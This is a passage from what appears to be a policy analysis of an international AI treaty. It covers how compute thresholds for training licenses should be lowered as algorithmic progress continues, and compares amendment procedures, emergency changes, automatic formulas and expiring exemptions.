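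Training runs are also getting larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites 4.1-fold annual growth in the compute used to train notable models, and Bengio and colleagues put it at about fivefold. Spending on compute is rising at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though these figures cover more than training.

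Larger training runs and a falling threshold would bring many new developers under the treaty. Suppose a company's largest run uses a hundredth of the threshold. If its runs grow 4.1-fold a year and the parties lower the threshold tenfold a year, the company will need a license in about 15 months. The treaty should therefore offer a cheap, quick license for models that pose little danger. Otherwise, inspectors will have too many files to read any of them well.

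### From a test result to a binding threshold

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the technical body shows that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon. The parties had set the threshold at 10²⁵ because that capability used to need ten times as much compute, so the threshold is now ten times too high. A tenfold fall in the compute needed takes about a year if *d* is 3.6 months and about 27 months if it is 8. Testing every three months should have revealed the problem much earlier.

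The technical body proposes a threshold of 10²⁴ the same day. The next table compares how long such a proposal might take under each procedure. Its last two columns show how much further the compute needed would fall during the observed time, or during the 120 days of the model clause, which no treaty has tried.

| Procedure | Legal minimum, in days | Observed time, in days | Further reduction, *d* = 8 | Further reduction, *d* = 3.6 |
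|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model clause | 120 | None | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| EU delegated act | 92 | 345 (export list, 2025) | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| Wassenaar consensus | None | About 370 (computer formula, 2005–06) | 2.9 | 10 |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | 365 | At least 407 (Quito, 2018) | 3.2 | 13 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 270 | 600 (Novichok agents) | 5.5 | 44 |
| MARPOL annex | 670 | About 670 (fuel reports, 2016) | 6.7 | 68 |
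| International Health Regulations | 487 | About 1,340 (2024 amendments) | 45 | About 4,700 |
| Ordinary amendment | None | At least 956 (London, 1990) | 15 | About 410 |

The figures are not perfectly comparable. The legal minimum assumes that no meeting chooses a special date and that officials send their notices at once. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, it also assumes that the Executive Council makes its recommendation immediately. The observed times for the Montreal Protocol and MARPOL include the six months' notice that governments must receive before voting on a proposal. The EU's minimum starts when the Commission adopts an act under the AI Act, because the law sets no deadline for preparing one. The EU's observed time starts with the Wassenaar list that the Commission was copying. It would be only 68 days if counted from the Commission's adoption. Much of the time for the health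 amendments went into negotiating a large package.

A short legal minimum doesn't guarantee a quick decision. The EU has the shortest minimum in the table, but its export list took almost four times that long. Most of the difference comes from steps that have no deadline.

If Ho's best guess is right, even the EU's 345 days would be too slow. By the time the new threshold of 10²⁴ took effect, the capability would need only 1.1 × 10²³ operations. If the change took 600 days, the capability would need only 2.3 × 10²² operations, which an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could perform in under three weeks. If *d* were 8 months, the capability would need 1.8 × 10²³ operations after 600 days, so the new threshold would still be more than five times too high.

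Under the model clause, the panel would publish its opinion by 31 March, the vote would close on 30 May, and the threshold would bind every party on 29 June. By then the capability would need 4.7 × 10²³ operations if *d* is 3.6. That is less than half the new threshold, so the technical body would have to propose another change as soon as its tests showed this. If *d* is 8, the capability would need 7.1 × 10²³ operations, and the new threshold could stay in force a little longer.

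The parties can't avoid the second round by choosing a lower number at the start, because item 6 limits one change to a factor of ten. This limit reassures legislatures, but it makes a long-neglected threshold slower to correct. The limit causes less trouble when the technical body acts early. If tests found the capability at 5 × 10²⁴, half the original threshold, a proposal could allow for expected progress over the next 120 days and set the threshold at 2.3 × 10²⁴. Every proposal should use such a forecast and print the assumed value of *d* beside it so that governments can dispute it.

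An AI update could take longer than the planned 120 days. The Novichok listing took two-thirds longer than its deadlines suggested, and the same proportional delay would extend an AI update to 200 days. The compute needed would then fall by a factor of 1.8 or 3.5 before the new number took effect.

### Temporary emergency changes

An emergency power can cover the months before the vote. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of its technical body lower a threshold immediately, but only for 30 days. In the case above, a reduction made on 1 March would lapse on 31 March, but the permanent reduction would not take effect until 29 June. The old threshold of 10²⁵ would return for the 90 days in between, and developers would know the dates in advance.

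An emergency change should therefore last only as long as the ordinary procedure takes. Under the model clause, that is 120 days, or less if the parties reject the proposal sooner. The change should only tighten the limit, and by no more than a factor of ten. One laboratory's result could be enough to trigger an emergency change, since a second laboratory's result might take weeks.

The head of the technical body could abuse this power by using it repeatedly. She might let a rejected reduction lapse, change the number slightly and issue it again. The treaty can forbid a second emergency change for the same capability within a year unless the parties agree to it. The exception allows for a second real emergency within that year.

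A government could also use the power against a competitor. Suppose an American company has applied for a license for a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations on a new kind of model, and a Chinese laboratory reports an alarming result two days before the decision. The result may be genuine, but a four-month delay would help Chinese companies either way. The same suspicion would arise if the countries were reversed.

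Developers have their own ways to avoid an emergency change. A company that hears of one in advance can start its training run early and argue that the new threshold doesn't apply. It can also split the run into two parts, each below the threshold, and combine the results later. The emergency rule must therefore cover runs already in progress, and the counting rule must add together all the training that contributes to one model.

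A small supervisory office, separate from the technical body and answerable to all the parties, could look for these problems. It would compare the date of each emergency change with pending license applications and check whether the changes repeatedly burdened one country's companies. It would also check records from monitored chips for a jump in use just before an announcement, which would suggest a leak.

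The office should also publish how many emergency changes the parties later confirm. If they confirm only one in five, the technical body is probably acting on weak evidence, though it may be waiting too long to act if they confirm every one. But governments can reject a sound proposal for political reasons, so the office would need to look at the later tests as well as the votes.

### Thresholds that move by formula

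A treaty can also lower the threshold automatically. The Montreal Protocol's phase-out schedules do something similar, with limits on a chemical that fall on fixed dates without another vote. For AI, the annex could use the same halving time as the estimates above:

threshold after *t* months = starting threshold ÷ 2^(*t*/*d*)

If the threshold starts at 10²⁵ and *d* is 12, it would fall to 5 × 10²⁴ after one year and 2.5 × 10²⁴ after two. Companies could plan for the reductions, and every legislature would see the whole schedule before ratifying the treaty.

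The formula also makes it harder for the United States or China to block a reduction. When every reduction needs a vote, either country can preserve the old threshold by voting no. If the threshold falls automatically, a government that wants to stop it must win a vote. A formula may therefore be the best protection against deadlock between the two countries, but it will be hard to negotiate because both will see that it weakens their veto.

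The main risk is a wrong value of *d*. If the formula used 8 months and the true figure was 3.6, the threshold would be too high by a factor of about 12 after two years. If the formula used 3.6 and the true figure was 12, the threshold would be too low by a factor of 25, and inspectors would spend much of their time on harmless models.

Past rates may also be a poor guide to progress under a treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research that makes training more efficient. It also requires every run above 10²² operations to use only methods on a list the technical body has approved. If those rules worked, *d* would become much longer. A formula based on the years before the treaty would then keep lowering the threshold to account for progress that was no longer happening.

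Governments would game a fixed formula during the negotiations. A country with strong AI companies would argue for a long halving time, and it could easily find an estimate to support its case because published ones range from 2 to 12 months. A formula based on regular measurements of progress would need less guesswork at the start, but companies could influence it every year. A developer could keep its most efficient models out of the tests to make progress appear slower and keep the threshold high.

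The technical body could detect a bad formula by dividing the threshold by the lowest compute at which its tests find a listed capability. A result of 2 or more would trigger a proposal under item 1. A result that stayed well below 1 would suggest the threshold was falling too fast, though it could also mean developers were hiding something.

To find out which, inspectors need to see how companies train their models. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have governments give the technical body all the training code and data for any run above 10²² operations before the run starts. Staff could then repeat part of a company's method on a small scale and compare its efficiency with that of published methods. But Ho notes that some improvements look good in small experiments and fail in large ones, while others may help only at large scale.

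The safest version would use a slow formula and leave any further cuts to votes. With *d* set at 12 months, the low end of Ho's range, the threshold would seldom fall faster than the evidence justified. If Ho's best guess is right, the threshold would still be 25 times too high after two years, so the parties would need to agree on further cuts. If they failed to, the threshold would at least have fallen to a quarter of its original level.

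### Limits that expire unless renewed

An expiry date makes governments review a rule, but its effect depends on what replaces the rule. If nothing replaces an expired training limit, the United States or China could abolish the limit under the model clause by blocking its renewal. Either could also threaten to block renewal unless the other parties gave it something unrelated, such as a lower tariff.

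Developers could also take advantage of the date. A company might prepare its data and chips for a very large training run and start it the day after the limit expired. If the parties restored the limit three weeks later, the company would argue that its run had been legal when it began.

The treaty can avoid this by making only the looser rules expire. For example, if the parties raised the threshold from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁴, it could return to 10²⁴ after 12 months unless they renewed the increase. A deadlock would leave the stricter limit in place. This favors caution, and governments that worry about permanent overregulation will object to that. They can still use the vote in item 4 or, if the evidence was wrong, the easier one in item 8.

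Exemptions need an expiry date even more. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even from the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Either the United States or China can veto an exemption, but the article sets no end date for exemptions. A company could present a general model as a medical one, obtain the exemption and gradually add other training. If exemptions lasted only one year, the company would have to show every year that the model was still mostly medical.

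Expiry can also fail, less visibly, if renewal becomes routine. Governments may approve a long list of exemptions at the end of a meeting because nobody has time to read the files. The supervisory office could check whether each renewal included a test from the past year and whether the parties had ever refused or narrowed a renewal. An exemption without a new test would expire on schedule, even if nobody objected.

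The office should also watch how companies use their chips as an exemption nears its end. Suppose a developer normally performs 5 × 10²³ operations a month under a medical exemption, then performs 3 × 10²⁴ in the last month, six times its usual amount. It may only be finishing a project before the deadline, but inspectors should examine the finished model before the parties decide whether to renew the exemption.
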